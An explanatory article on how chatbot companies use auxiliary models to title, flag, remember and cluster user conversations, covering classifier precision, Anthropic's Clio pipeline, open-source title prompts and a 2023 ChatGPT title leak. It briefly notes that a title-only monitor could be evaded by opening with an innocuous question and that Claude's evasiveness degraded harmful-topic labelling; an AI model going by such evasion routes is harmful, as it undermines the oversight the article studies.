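# Automatic titles, summaries and labels on AI conversations as a form of monitoring

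## How auxiliary models label conversations

Companies that offer AI chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude run more than one model on what their users write. One model writes the answer. Others, called auxiliary models, process the same conversation for other purposes, such as giving it a title, checking it for signs of danger, saving facts for later chats or counting what people use the product for. Each auxiliary model attaches a label to the conversation or the user, which can be a title, a summary, a category or a score. The label is usually a few words or a number, while the raw conversation, meaning the full text of what the user and the chatbot wrote, can run to many pages.

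Most labels help organize conversations, such as a title that helps a user find last month's recipe. But some lead a company to warn a user, close an account or contact the police, so labelling is also a form of monitoring. How concerning this is depends on who reads the label, whether it can be traced to a person, and how often it is wrong.

### Why models do the reading

By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day, or about 29,000 a second, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. If a person needed ten seconds to read each message, reading one day's messages would take about 870,000 people a full eight-hour shift. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at that time. By November 2026 it had 1.2 billion, as the Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026).

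Even a company that could hire the readers would have reasons not to. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, the paper that introduced Anthropic's system for summarising and grouping conversations, point out that users share sensitive personal and business information with chatbots. They add that the work is repetitive and can expose reviewers to distressing material. (Anthropic renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" in August 2026.)

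The companies have models read conversations first. It is debatable whether this solves the privacy problem. A model will not recognise a neighbour in the text and tell others, but its output can stay in a database, where a person can read it later. If someone does, the claim that "no human read your conversation" may no longer be true.

### One conversation, four labels

In an invented example, a user writes that their 81-year-old father has come home from hospital with morphine for pain and a sleeping tablet. The user asks how many hours should pass between doses and how much would be too much. The chatbot explains in general terms why the two drugs are risky together and advises calling the pharmacist before giving anything extra.

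The awkward part is the second question. A careful son or daughter would ask it, and so would someone planning an overdose.

Four auxiliary models might produce the labels below. The conversation and the labels are invented, but the labels' formats follow ones that companies have documented.

| Auxiliary model | Possible label | Who can read it | Account-linked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title model | "Dad's morphine schedule" | The user, in the list of chats | Yes |
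| Safety classifier | Flagged: false. Self-harm/instructions: 0.21. Illicit: 0.04 | Automated systems and authorised staff | Yes |
| Memory model | "Looks after an elderly father" (nothing about the drugs) | The user; on a business plan, administrators too | Yes |
| Usage-analysis model | "The user's overall request for the assistant is to explain how to space a parent's pain medication." Group: "Explain medication use and side effects" | Analysts, who normally see only the group | Not in research results |

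Writing a title is the simplest labelling task. Open WebUI is a chat interface that organisations can host themselves. Its *Task Models* documentation describes a background call, separate from the one that produces the answer, in which a model returns a few words as the title. Open WebUI recommends a small, fast model for this, because a reasoning model would take seconds longer and cost more to produce a three-word title.

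According to that documentation, background calls bypass filters that administrators install to redact or log chat messages, so the title model may receive text that a filter would have removed. If the model does not return a title in the expected format, the software uses the user's entire first message as the title. The question about the father's morphine would then be visible in the sidebar to anyone who looks at the screen.

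A classifier is a model that assigns a conversation to a fixed category or gives it a score. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for outside developers, describes the output of one such model. It returns an overall true-or-false value named "flagged", plus a true-or-false value and a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories. The categories include violence, harassment, self-harm and "illicit", which covers advice on how to commit illicit acts. There is no category for medicine, so the model can only score the morphine question by how closely it resembles something on the list. A question about how much morphine is too much resembles a request for self-harm instructions at least a little.

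OpenAI runs an internal version of this tool on the prompts, answers and uploads in ChatGPT. When the tool detects a problem, OpenAI typically warns the user or blocks the answer, and in rare cases it bans the account. Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models with special prompts or extra training, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). Based on their results, the system may change how Claude responds during the conversation by adding instructions to its system prompt, the standing text that the model receives along with the user's words.

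A flag marks a conversation or account for action or human review. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes trained reviewers who look at flagged activity together with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, because automated systems can miss intent or nuance. They may dismiss the case, find a violation or pass it on for closer investigation. Microsoft lets authorised employees open flagged material only after a manager approves the request, and they then confirm or correct the classifier's decision. If the morphine conversation were flagged by mistake, a reviewer might read all of it, and that reviewer would also be the user's best chance of getting the mistake corrected.

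Memory models write notes for use in later conversations. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists the user's projects, their preferences and the people in their life among the things Claude saves. By default, Claude leaves out health and other sensitive subjects. So it could plausibly save a note about a user's elderly father, but it should not save one about the father's morphine unless the user has turned sensitive topics on. OpenAI likewise trains ChatGPT not to remember health details on its own initiative.

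Both companies let users read, correct and delete what the memory model has written. However, ChatGPT's memory summary can leave out details that the chatbot may still use, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. On Claude's business plans, the workspace owner cannot open an employee's memories directly, but the workspace's data exports include them.

The usage-analysis model is the only one of the four used to study users as a group rather than this particular user. According to Anthropic, Claude answers a fixed set of questions, or facets, about each conversation in a sample, such as what task the user is working on. Software then groups similar answers into clusters, and Claude describes each cluster. An analyst would learn, for example, that some number of people asked about medication. Outside researchers can sometimes work with such results, as when Anthropic let three research institutions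 run their own studies in 2026. OpenAI offers ChatGPT usage data for anyone to download.

### Which labels lead back to a person

A label is account-linked if someone can trace it to the user's account. Output is aggregate if it describes many users' conversations together and names no account. The same label can start out account-linked and later become part of an aggregate, so the two categories don't divide neatly between safety models and research models.

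*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) compared how people used the chatbot with how they felt. The study ran automated classifiers over the conversations of heavy users of its voice mode, and over a random sample from a control group, without any human reading the text. It also showed users a pop-up survey, and matched heavy users' answers to their classifier results through a user identifier. The published results describe groups, but during the study each heavy user's labels were attached to that user.

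Labels from Anthropic's Clio can also be either anonymous or traceable to an account, depending on the purpose of the run. Research runs drop groups that contain too few accounts, but Tamkin and colleagues state that results from safety runs can lead authorised staff back to individual accounts. Anthropic also produces other summaries specifically to find misuse by single accounts. Whether a label is anonymous therefore depends on what the company keeps and who has access to it, and can't be determined from the type of model alone.

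The user sees the title and can look up the memory, but does not ordinarily see the safety score or the usage summary. Of the four labels in the morphine case, only the safety score is both linked to the account and not ordinarily visible to the user, and it is also the label most likely to have consequences.

The controls users have do not cover this labeling. OpenAI notes that turning off ChatGPT's memory does not disable the limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

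### What the company oversees, and what stays hidden

"Oversight" here means that the company monitors both its users and its own models. OpenAI's moderation tool can score the user's text and the chatbot's answer separately. Harmful outputs that Anthropic's detection systems find can lead the company to change how it trains Claude. If the chatbot in the invented case had simply stated a fatal dose, a flag on its answer would be useful evidence about the model, even if the user's motives were innocent.

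Both purposes use the same text. A company cannot check what its model told people about morphine without processing what they asked about it. That is a fair argument for some monitoring, but it does not by itself justify linking every result to an account or keeping it.

The companies don't deny any of this. OpenAI's privacy policy states that the company uses prompts to prevent fraud, illegal activity and misuse, and Gizmodo reported that OpenAI has acknowledged using both automated systems and human reviewers. But the label on a particular conversation stays hidden. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists warnings, account restrictions and a route for appeals, and it states that the company "may" notify a user when it takes action. It describes no way to look up a score or to learn that a reviewer opened a chat and closed the case. If a classifier flagged the morphine conversation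 and a reviewer dismissed the flag, the user would probably never find out.

### How often a flag is right

When a classifier flags a harmless conversation, the result is a false positive. When it passes over a dangerous one, the result is a false negative. Two measures follow from these errors, and they answer different questions:

- Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are truly of the kind sought. It is the number of true flags divided by all flags.
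- Recall is the share of conversations of that kind that the classifier flags. It is the number of true flags divided by all the cases that exist.

A classifier can do well on one and terribly on the other, usually because of the base rate, meaning how common the thing sought is.

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations, 100 of which are dangerous. A classifier catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. It correctly flags 90 conversations and misses 10, so its recall is 90%. It also wrongly flags about 1,000 of the other 999,900, so its precision is 90 divided by roughly 1,090, or about 8%.

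| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |

Eleven out of every twelve flags land on someone who did nothing dangerous. The morphine user could easily be among them.

Overall accuracy does not reveal this problem. The classifier labels 99.9% of the conversations correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would be correct 99.99% of the time. The problem arises because dangerous conversations are rare, not because the classifier is poor. If they were ten times as common, the same classifier with the same error rates would reach a precision of about 47%. To reach 50% at the original base rate, it would have to cut its false flags to 90, or about one in every 11,000 harmless conversations.

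If a model gives scores, the company can also change the threshold above which a conversation is flagged. A lower threshold generally catches more of the dangerous cases but also flags more harmless ones, so someone has to decide how many wrongly flagged users to accept for each additional detection.

Whether 8% precision is acceptable depends on what the service does with a flagged conversation. If a flag only sends the conversation to a trained reviewer, the classifier has reduced a million conversations to 1,090 and kept nine-tenths of the dangerous ones, which is very good for safety. But about 1,000 people have had a harmless private conversation opened. If a flag closed accounts automatically, the service would ban eleven harmless users for each dangerous one. Nobody can judge whether a system is fair from a precision figure alone, or from a company's assurance that its classifier is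 99.9% accurate.

Recall is harder to measure than precision. To estimate precision, reviewers can read the flagged conversations and count the mistakes. To estimate recall, they have to find the conversations the classifier missed, which in this example are 10 among nearly 999,000. A random check of 10,000 unflagged conversations would most likely find none of them. Claims about what share of dangerous conversations a system catches therefore deserve more suspicion than claims about how often its flags are right.

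Either measurement requires comparing labels with raw conversations, which outsiders cannot do with a company's private data. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, offered people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to collect their chats, and published about a million of the conversations. Researchers can run a labelling system on this collection and check its output against what people wrote, although users who agree to publication may write differently than they would in private.

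## Chat titles in ChatGPT and similar products

The title is the label users see most often, because the sidebar shows it every time they open the program. Title generation is easiest to study in open-source chat programs, because their developers publish the exact instructions given to the title model.

### How a program makes a title

LibreChat is an open-source program that lets an organisation connect its staff to models from several companies. Under the default settings in LibreChat's *Shared Endpoint Settings*, a title comes about like this:

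1. The user sends a first message.
2. LibreChat passes the message to the main model for an answer and, at the same moment, to the title model.
3. The title model receives an instruction to identify the language and write a concise title in it, of "5 words or less, no punctuation or quotation".
4. The title appears in the sidebar, usually within a second or two.

The title often appears before the answer is complete. This is pleasant for the user, but the model has named the whole conversation from one message. Administrators can set LibreChat to wait for the full answer before generating a title, as it used to.

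Unless an administrator chooses otherwise, the model that answers the user also writes the title. Open WebUI has the same default and suggests cheaper replacements, such as GPT-5.4-nano or Claude Haiku 4.5. For organisations that run models on their own hardware, its suggestions include a model with only two billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. LibreChat's documentation includes a sample configuration in which users chat with an OpenAI model while an Anthropic model writes the titles. Under that configuration, a user who chose OpenAI for a sensitive question would also send their first message to Anthropic.

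Open WebUI has changed what its title model reads. In version 0.3.20, according to Open WebUI's *Environment Variable Configuration*, the model read only the user's prompt, and the software cut the middle out of very long ones. By version 0.6.9, it read the last two messages of the chat, which after a first exchange are one question and one answer. In that version, a separate call also gave each chat subject tags such as "Health" or "Politics", based on the last six messages. The developers instructed the tag model to answer only "General" if the chat had fewer than three messages, although two were enough for a title.

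Two other products generate titles in much the same way. Hasura's *Chat Titles* describes PromptQL, a tool for asking questions about a company's data. OpenCode is an open-source coding agent whose title prompt is public.

| Program | What the title model reads | Length limit |
|---|---|---|
| LibreChat | The first message | 5 words |
| Open WebUI (version 0.6.9) | The last two messages | 3 to 5 words, plus an emoji |
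| Hasura PromptQL | The first message, the first answer and the planned database steps | 7 words |
| OpenCode | The first message | 50 characters |

The evidence for ChatGPT is weaker because it comes from a user's observation, not company documentation. In *Names of Past Chats Generated as Summaries?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user says ChatGPT names a chat after the first prompt or prompts unless it is given a name. This is consistent with how the other programs work.

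### When the conversation changes subject

Suppose the user whose father takes morphine instead starts by asking for help with a letter requesting time off work to care for him. The title model generates "Carer's Leave Request Letter". Ten messages later, the letter is finished and the user asks how much morphine the father can safely have. The next thirty messages are all about morphine, but the title doesn't change.

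If the subjects came up in the opposite order, the title "Dad's Morphine Schedule" would sit above a conversation that is mostly about employment. Anyone glancing at the sidebar would be wrong about the main subject in both cases, and in the second the user would probably scroll past the letter when looking for it.

Waiting slightly longer before writing the title helps only with false starts. Discourse, a program for running online forums, also titles chat threads between people. According to Discourse's *Helper*, it waits five minutes by default, or until a thread has five replies, to let enough context build up. That would still be too early for the morphine conversation, which the program would have to retitle later. LibreChat and Hasura, by contrast, both describe a model call at the start of a chat.

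There appears to be no published figure for the accuracy of chat titles, but some users have complained about them. One Discourse user wrote that titles in the forum's AI bot were usually random and unrelated to the first message. Another participant replied that this should not happen but said they had seen it.

The nearest measurements come from other kinds of text. *From Text Segmentation to Smart Chaptering* (2024) tested models that title the sections of video transcripts. The models did better when they read more of the text, and better still when they could see the titles of earlier sections. This suggests that a chat title based on one message trades some accuracy for speed, though the video data can't show how much.

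*Automatic Generation of Titles for Research Papers Using Language Models* (2026) compared generated titles with the ones the papers' own authors had written, and three annotators rated both without knowing which was which. A chat has no such reference title, so someone would have to read whole conversations, perhaps from WildChat, and judge whether each title fits most of the messages or only the first two. The study would not be difficult, and it is a bit surprising that no one seems to have done it.

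### The March 2023 exposure

On March 20, 2023, some ChatGPT users could see titles from another user's chat history. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces the fault to an open-source library called redis-py. ChatGPT's servers used the library to communicate with Redis, a fast data store where OpenAI kept copies of user information to avoid checking its main database for every request.

The servers shared a pool of connections to this store. Each connection returned replies in the order the requests were sent. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply stayed in the connection. The next request on that connection then received it, even if that request was for a different user.

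Usually the result was an error. But sometimes the leftover data matched the type the server expected, and the server accepted it as valid. A server requesting one user's list of titles could then receive someone else's. The bug did harm only when servers cancelled requests, and a change OpenAI introduced at 1 a.m. Pacific time that Monday caused a spike in cancellations.

OpenAI took ChatGPT offline and sent a patch to the library's maintainers. It also added checks that data from the store belongs to the user requesting it. Its investigation found two further possible leaks:

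- Users may have seen the first message of someone else's newly created conversation, if both were active at around the same time.
- The bug may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. These included names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, but never full card numbers.

OpenAI believed that extremely few users had data that actually reached someone else, but it gave no count for chat titles. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Twitter that "a small percentage of users" had been able to see other users' chat titles, as quoted in TechRadar's *It wasn't just you, ChatGPT just fixed a 'significant' bug*.

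### What a title alone gives away

A list of chat titles is more informative than a single title. TechRadar thought that people who saw only the titles would not know what the conversations were really about, which is true of any one title on its own. flyingpenguin's blog post *Privacy Violations Shutdown OpenAI ChatGPT and Beg Investigation* collected screenshots that users had posted. One list contained an "Oral Chinese Proficiency Test" next to chats about superconductors and sailing in Phuket. Another mentioned Fitrah and Oneness, which suggests an interest in Islam. A colleague might have recognized either user from the list, though a stranger could not have.

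At home, people already know whose chats they are seeing, so a single title can be enough for them to draw a conclusion about the user. Geula, in *Feature request*, a post on OpenAI's forum, described people handing their phone to a child or a colleague for a quick ChatGPT question. The lock screen doesn't protect the chat titles then, because the owner has just unlocked the phone. If the sidebar contains a title such as "Questions for a Divorce Lawyer" (an invented example), the other person can draw a conclusion without opening the chat. That conclusion may be wrong, since the user might have been asking on behalf of a sister.

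Employers can often see far more than titles. In the older version of Open WebUI described above, administrators could open every user's chats by default. On ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu plans, the organisation can get conversation logs through OpenAI's Compliance Platform. A manager would still find a list of titles quickest to skim, and the titles could determine which conversations the manager opens. This is an inference, as neither company describes employers doing this.

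Courts also tend to work from the text of the conversations. Stanford CIS (2025), a centre for internet law at Stanford, quotes OpenAI as saying that its responses to warrants include "content data, such as text or files input or output". TechSpot reports that a Washington Post review found chatbot conversations cited in 12 public court cases over two years. In one case, lawyers defending social media companies obtained the ChatGPT history of the teenager suing the companies, including a question about a possible settlement. In a Florida murder case, Levenson reports for CNN, prosecutors quoted questions that the suspect had allegedly typed into ChatGPT.

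A title would be weaker evidence than any of this, because the user did not write it. If a model titles a chat "Hiding Evidence From Police", a lawyer who presented those words as the user's would be making a serious mistake. Titles could matter more earlier, before anyone has read the conversations. TechSpot lists phone searches among the ways conversations are discovered, and someone searching an unlocked phone would probably see the titles in the sidebar first.

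### Renaming, deleting and locking a chat

Users can rename a chat, but this does not change the conversation itself. ChatGPT's search looks for keywords in both the title and the text, according to OpenAI's *How do I search my chat history in ChatGPT?* A chat about morphine renamed "Groceries" will still turn up in a search for "morphine".

Archiving a chat removes it from the sidebar but keeps it in the account. According to OpenAI's *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT*, users cannot recover a deleted chat, even with help from the support team. OpenAI may still keep its own copy for some time after the user deletes the chat.

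In some products, the administrator can switch off automatic titles. When they are off, Hasura's software uses the first few characters of the user's message instead, which can be more revealing than a paraphrase.

OpenAI introduced locked chats on October 20, 2026, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Locking removes a conversation from the regular history, the pinned chats and search. The user can open it from a separate "Locked chats" area with a four-digit PIN or, on some phones, a face or fingerprint scan. According to OpenAI's *Using locked chats in ChatGPT*, the sidebar may still show the "Locked chats" entry while hiding the titles inside, so a relative who looks at the sidebar could see that the feature is there but not what the user has put in it.

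Locking a chat protects it from someone who borrows the user's phone, but does little else. It does not add end-to-end encryption, which would prevent OpenAI from reading the chat. Nor does it change the retention period or the user's model-training setting, or override safety requirements or legal obligations. Tronco (2026), in *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN*, adds that locked chats still appear in the Compliance Platform's logs, so locking a chat at work hides it from nearby colleagues but not from the employer. Anyone who already has a shared link can also still see the part of the chat that the user shared.

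What ChatGPT remembers from new messages in a locked chat can carry over to other locked chats, but not to regular ones. Locking a chat does not move anything ChatGPT remembered before then.

A user who forgets the PIN can reset it, but the reset permanently deletes every locked chat, along with memories and files that exist only behind the old PIN. Neither OpenAI's support team nor a workspace administrator can undo the deletion.

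### Whether titles feed safety systems

No company is known to have said that it uses chat titles to detect misuse or danger, which is fairly weak evidence that none does. The documentation for LibreChat, Open WebUI and Hasura presents titles as a way to organise chats, but manuals and help pages mostly explain features, so the omission is not a denial. A company would be more likely to disclose such a use in a privacy policy or a system card, the technical report it publishes with a new model.

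Titles probably don't play a large part in monitoring. OpenAI's moderation tool already processes the prompts and answers, and a title based on the first exchange would add little. A system that looked only at titles would have missed the question about a dangerous dose in the leave letter example, because it came ten messages in. Anyone with bad intentions could avoid detection by such a system in the same way, by opening with a question about recipes.

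ChatGPT's temporary chats stay out of the user's history unless the user saves them, but OpenAI's *Temporary chat FAQ* states that the company may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Any use OpenAI makes of that copy does not depend on the chat having an entry in the sidebar.

Still, titles are short, linked to accounts and already there, so they would be easy to search. It is more plausible that human reviewers would use them for monitoring. OpenAI's reviewers look at a flagged user's behaviour over time, and a list of chat titles would give them a convenient overview of the account, though no source confirms that they see one. If they do, a title like "Lethal Morphine Dose" could influence a reviewer before they open the conversation, even though a small model wrote it from a worried relative's first message.

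Anthropic's Clio also produces titles, but they name clusters of similar conversations and are unrelated to the chat titles in a user's sidebar. Anthropic uses Clio's results in safety work.

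## Anthropic's Clio: how it summarises and groups conversations, and how accurately

Unlike a chat title, which describes one conversation to the person who had it, Clio's output is for Anthropic's analysts. In a research run, they see only the names, descriptions and sizes of clusters of conversations. Its summaries of individual conversations stay in an environment that only a few authorised staff can access.

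Tamkin and colleagues published Clio's design in unusual detail, including the prompts. They also ran Clio on WildChat and published some of the labels alongside the conversations. One user played Jailbreak, a game on Roblox. The user asked why their crew would want to play ranked three-against-three matches when the top crews are online rather than when they aren't, and told the chatbot not to focus on generic reasons such as "sKiLl ImPrOvEmEnT".

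### From a conversation to a sentence

A Clio run starts with a random sample of either conversations or Claude's answers. If analysts sample answers, they then remove duplicates from the same conversation. This second method favours long conversations, which contain more answers. Analysts can also have a model screen the sample with a yes-or-no question, as Anthropic did before the 2024 US election to pick out conversations about politics and voting.

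Clio then extracts facets from each conversation. Ordinary code can compute some facets, such as the number of messages, but others, such as the user's request, require a model. In 2024 Anthropic used Claude 3 Haiku, a small, cheap model, for this. Anthropic instructed it to answer in English, in at most two sentences, and to leave out names, locations and all other proper nouns. To keep the answers uniform, Anthropic also supplied the opening words, "The user's overall request for the assistant is to", and the model completed the sentence.

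For the Jailbreak player, the model wrote that the user wanted reasons why their crew "might want to engage in ranked 3v3 matches against top crews", beyond generic skill improvement. This is close, but it omits the comparison between playing when the top crews are online and when they are offline. The summary also includes the game's name, although the prompt forbids proper nouns. The name is harmless here, but the error shows why Anthropic adds further privacy checks later in the process.

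The same prompt instructs the model to be specific about harm, to assume neither good nor bad faith, and not to avoid sensitive topics, because "specificity around potentially harmful conversations is necessary for effective monitoring". One of its sample answers describes a user who asked how to make anthrax. Anthropic used this wording in research runs too, so even the summaries behind a chart of everyday uses come from a prompt written partly for monitoring. For the morphine conversation, a model following this prompt might well write that the user asked how much would be too much, whereas a blander prompt would have produced "asks about a parent's medication".

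### Embeddings and k-means

Clio then uses an embedding model to find similar sentences in this large collection. The model turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers, which work like coordinates on a map with 768 dimensions instead of two. It is trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together, even if they share few words. "Fix a broken dishwasher" would be near "repair a kitchen appliance" and far from "solve a trigonometry problem".

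Clio embeds the summary rather than the conversation itself, so the analyst's question (the facet) determines which conversations count as similar. If two people ask for help with the same programming error, one politely and one rudely, their conversations will be close together when the facet is about the task and further apart when it is about the user's tone.

To divide the points into groups, Clio uses k-means, a standard method from long before chatbots. The analyst chooses the number of groups, k, and the program does the following:

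1. It places k centres among the points, often at random.
2. It assigns every point to the nearest centre.
3. It moves each centre to the average position of its points.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the assignments stop changing.

Suppose each summary had only one coordinate, and six summaries sat at 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 12. Let k be 2, with the centres starting badly, at 1 and 2. The centre at 1 gets only the point at 1. The other centre gets the remaining five points and moves to their average, 7.6. Now the points at 2 and 3 are closer to the centre at 1, so they switch. The centres move to 2 and 11, and nothing changes after that.

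This works neatly because there is a wide gap between 3 and 10. Real conversations mostly don't have such gaps. Tamkin and colleagues describe them as a continuous spread, in which k-means finds neighbourhoods rather than separate groups. The method also puts every conversation in a group, so an unusual one goes to whichever centre is nearest.

Anthropic uses thousands of clusters for large samples but keeps the exact numbers (the values of k) secret. Someone who knew them could estimate how much coordinated abuse could take place on the service before it formed its own cluster. Withholding them is reasonable, but it means outsiders cannot reproduce a run exactly.

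Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026), in *CALLIOPE*, argue that the embedding step is "lossy". A language model writes a detailed sentence, the system reduces it to coordinates, and another model must then reconstruct what each group has in common. Their own system, built at Google, doesn't use coordinates. Instead, a language model proposes topics from the most common keywords and sorts each summary into one of them. Sorting over a million short utterances this way cost about $175, against about $40 for an earlier system that clusters embeddings as Clio does.

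### Naming the clusters and building the hierarchy

To name a cluster, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads 50 random summaries from inside it and 50 from just outside, then writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words. Without the outside summaries, the model could pick a name that fits neighbouring clusters equally well. Research runs then drop clusters that are too small or whose descriptions a model judges too revealing.

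Thousands of clusters are still too many to browse, so Clio groups them too. It embeds their names and descriptions and uses k-means to form neighbourhoods of about 40 clusters, few enough for Claude to read together. Claude proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, merges duplicates, and assigns every cluster to the category that fits best. Finally, Claude renames each category based on the clusters assigned to it.

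The number of groups shrinks by the same factor at each level. With L levels in total, that factor is (top categories / base clusters)^(1/(L − 1)). For 1,000 base clusters, 10 top categories and three levels, the factor is (10/1,000)^(1/2), or one tenth, so the middle level has about 100 groups.

The Jailbreak question travelled up the hierarchy like this:

| Level | Name |
|---|---|
| Base cluster | "Advise on competitive gaming strategies and rankings" |
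| Middle level | Strategy in competitive gaming and the sports business |
| Highest level | "Create and analyze diverse media content and entertainment" |

The base cluster fits well. At the middle level the question is grouped with sports business, and at the top level it counts as media content, although the player had not asked anyone to create or analyse any. No single step is absurd, but an analyst who saw only the top level would misunderstand the conversation. Published charts of AI use tend to show the top level. In Anthropic's chart of a million conversations from October 2024, the largest category was "Web and mobile application development", with just over 10%.

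Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. Extracting the summaries costs $45.00, naming the clusters $3.75, and building the hierarchy $0.06. The estimate assumes that each conversation is about 1,000 tokens long (tokens are word fragments, the unit in which companies price model use) and is summarised only once, so asking many questions about each conversation would cost more.

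### How accurate the labels are

Anthropic tested Clio on real conversations and on artificial ones. In each test it kept ordinary material apart from material that was potentially harmful.

| Test | Ordinary | Potentially harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Summary accurately reflects the conversation (200 real conversations) | 93% | 98% |
| Cluster name fits its contents (183 clusters) | 99% | 96% |
| Higher-level name fits its contents (183 groups) | 95% | 99% |
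| Conversation reaches the right known category (38,964 synthetic conversations) | 94% | 84% |

To check the summaries, reviewers had to read all 200 raw conversations, half of them random and half flagged by Anthropic's safety tools. The most common mistake occurred in long conversations about several topics, where the summary left out some of the user's requests and typically kept the more harmful ones. The random half contained only 100 conversations, so the true rate behind the 93% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 97%.

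The reviewers also checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to clusters. On average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. Many of the mistakes were subtle. For example, a cluster named "analyze business case studies" might include a conversation in which someone wanted a stock analysed, but not as part of a case study.

If 7% of ordinary conversations get a poor summary and 3% land in the wrong cluster, roughly one in ten has something wrong with its label, assuming the errors are independent. This may hardly matter for a chart of how people use Claude, since a cooking question filed under travel and a travel question filed under cooking cancel out in the totals. But both users' conversations are still mislabelled, which is one reason the company says it takes no automated action based on clusters alone.

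Anthropic measured all this in 2024, with models that are now several generations old. Newer models probably summarise better, but the company's 2026 guidance for researchers still cites the 3% figure from the original tests.

### What synthetic conversations can show

Checking each stage separately can miss errors that build on one another. To test summarising and grouping as one process, Anthropic needed conversations whose topics it already knew, so it had Claude write them. Staff chose 20 broad categories, such as financial planning. Claude divided each category into narrower subjects, wrote opening messages of varying length and tone in 15 languages, and continued each conversation as if with a real user. This produced 19,476 ordinary conversations.

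Clio summarised these conversations and grouped them into base clusters unaided. Anthropic then gave Clio the 20 original categories, and Clio assigned each cluster to one of them. It recovered the original categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing.

Clio was given the 20 categories, which made the task easier than discovering them. Anthropic also ran it without supplying them, and most of the categories it produced looked sensible. But a significant share of the questions about geopolitics went into a group called "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". That label isn't clearly wrong, but it is hard to see how an analyst could use it.

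Accuracy was similar across languages, ranging from 92.7% for Georgian to 95.4% for English, with languages such as Catalan and Armenian around 94%. This is encouraging for a system that writes all its summaries in English. However, Claude also wrote the Georgian conversations, so the test does not show how well Clio copes with the slang, spelling mistakes and switching between languages that occur when people type on a phone.

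Accuracy fell to 84% on the 19,488 conversations about harmful topics. Tamkin and colleagues think Claude's evasiveness explains part of the drop, by making it worse at both writing and labelling harmful conversations. Some categories also overlapped, so a conversation promoting a sham cure could reasonably belong under either pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

The main advantage of synthetic data is that the correct topic labels are known. Getting reliable labels for 19,476 real conversations would be very hard, because people would have to read them all. Synthetic data also exposes no one's private messages. A low score would have been strong evidence against Clio, because a system that fails on tidy conversations is unlikely to succeed on messy ones.

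A high score on this test is weaker evidence of Clio's accuracy on real conversations. Claude wrote each test conversation around one subject, whereas real users can change subject, for example from a leave letter to a question about morphine. The test scored only the 20 broad categories, so confusing two medical questions would not have counted as an error. It also spread the conversations evenly across languages, whereas real traffic is uneven.

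Another problem with any such score is that it depends on someone's choice of categories. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one analyst might sort film reviews by genre and another by whether the reviewer liked the film, and both would be right. Cohen and colleagues suggest testing the names directly, by showing a judge several conversations from one cluster along with several cluster descriptions and asking which description matches.

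### Three outside studies in 2026

In a pilot in spring 2026, Anthropic opened Clio to three outside groups: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models (Anthropic, 2026). Each group studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May without reading any of them. Stanford and Oxford used ordinary Claude chats, and METR used sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. All the conversations came from consumer accounts.

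The researchers wrote the facet questions, and Anthropic ran them and returned the clusters and counts. Under their agreements, Anthropic could review the work for privacy, misuse, confidential information and research accuracy, but it had no other say over the findings. Its staff read every open-ended cluster before sharing it. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that staff removed or altered between 1.8% and 3.3% of clusters in each study. When misuse was the reason, they removed only descriptions of how users had bypassed Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic also gives its safety team aggregate results that reveal misuse, so a research run can inform enforcement even though the results don't identify accounts.

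Stanford found that users usually direct the work and adapt Claude's output, and that about half of conversations contain some friction, such as a misunderstanding. Oxford's early results link Claude's warmth to more positive users. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time.

### Questions that worked on WildChat and failed on Claude

A small change in a question's wording can move thousands of conversations into a different category. Anthropic's own teams deal with this by revising their questions over several weeks. The outside groups could not do this because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review, so they tested their questions on WildChat instead.

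In the Stanford study *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand for each facet and compared their labels with those of Claude Haiku 4.5. At first the two agreed only 56% of the time. The researchers sharpened the definitions wherever they disagreed with the model, and continued until it got everything right.

That last figure, 100%, is weak evidence of accuracy, because the researchers adjusted the questions to fit those ten conversations and ten is a very small sample. Even on ten new conversations, a model that is right 75% of the time would get all ten right about once in 18 attempts.

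They then ran the questions on 10,000 more WildChat conversations and measured how much the answers varied using normalised entropy, which is 0 if every conversation gets the same label and 1 if the labels are spread evenly. Several of the main facets scored between 0.75 and 0.80. The answers to those questions therefore varied, but this doesn't show that they were correct, since a model that labelled conversations at random would score close to 1.

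WildChat also contains more casual and creative conversations than Claude's real traffic does. Some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on the Claude data, where researchers could not open a conversation to see what had gone wrong. In Oxford's case, Anthropic withdrew a facet because it strongly suspected that a misphrased question had led to misleading cluster descriptions. Staff caught that error when they reviewed the output, but they could easily have missed a subtler one that produced plausible-looking clusters.

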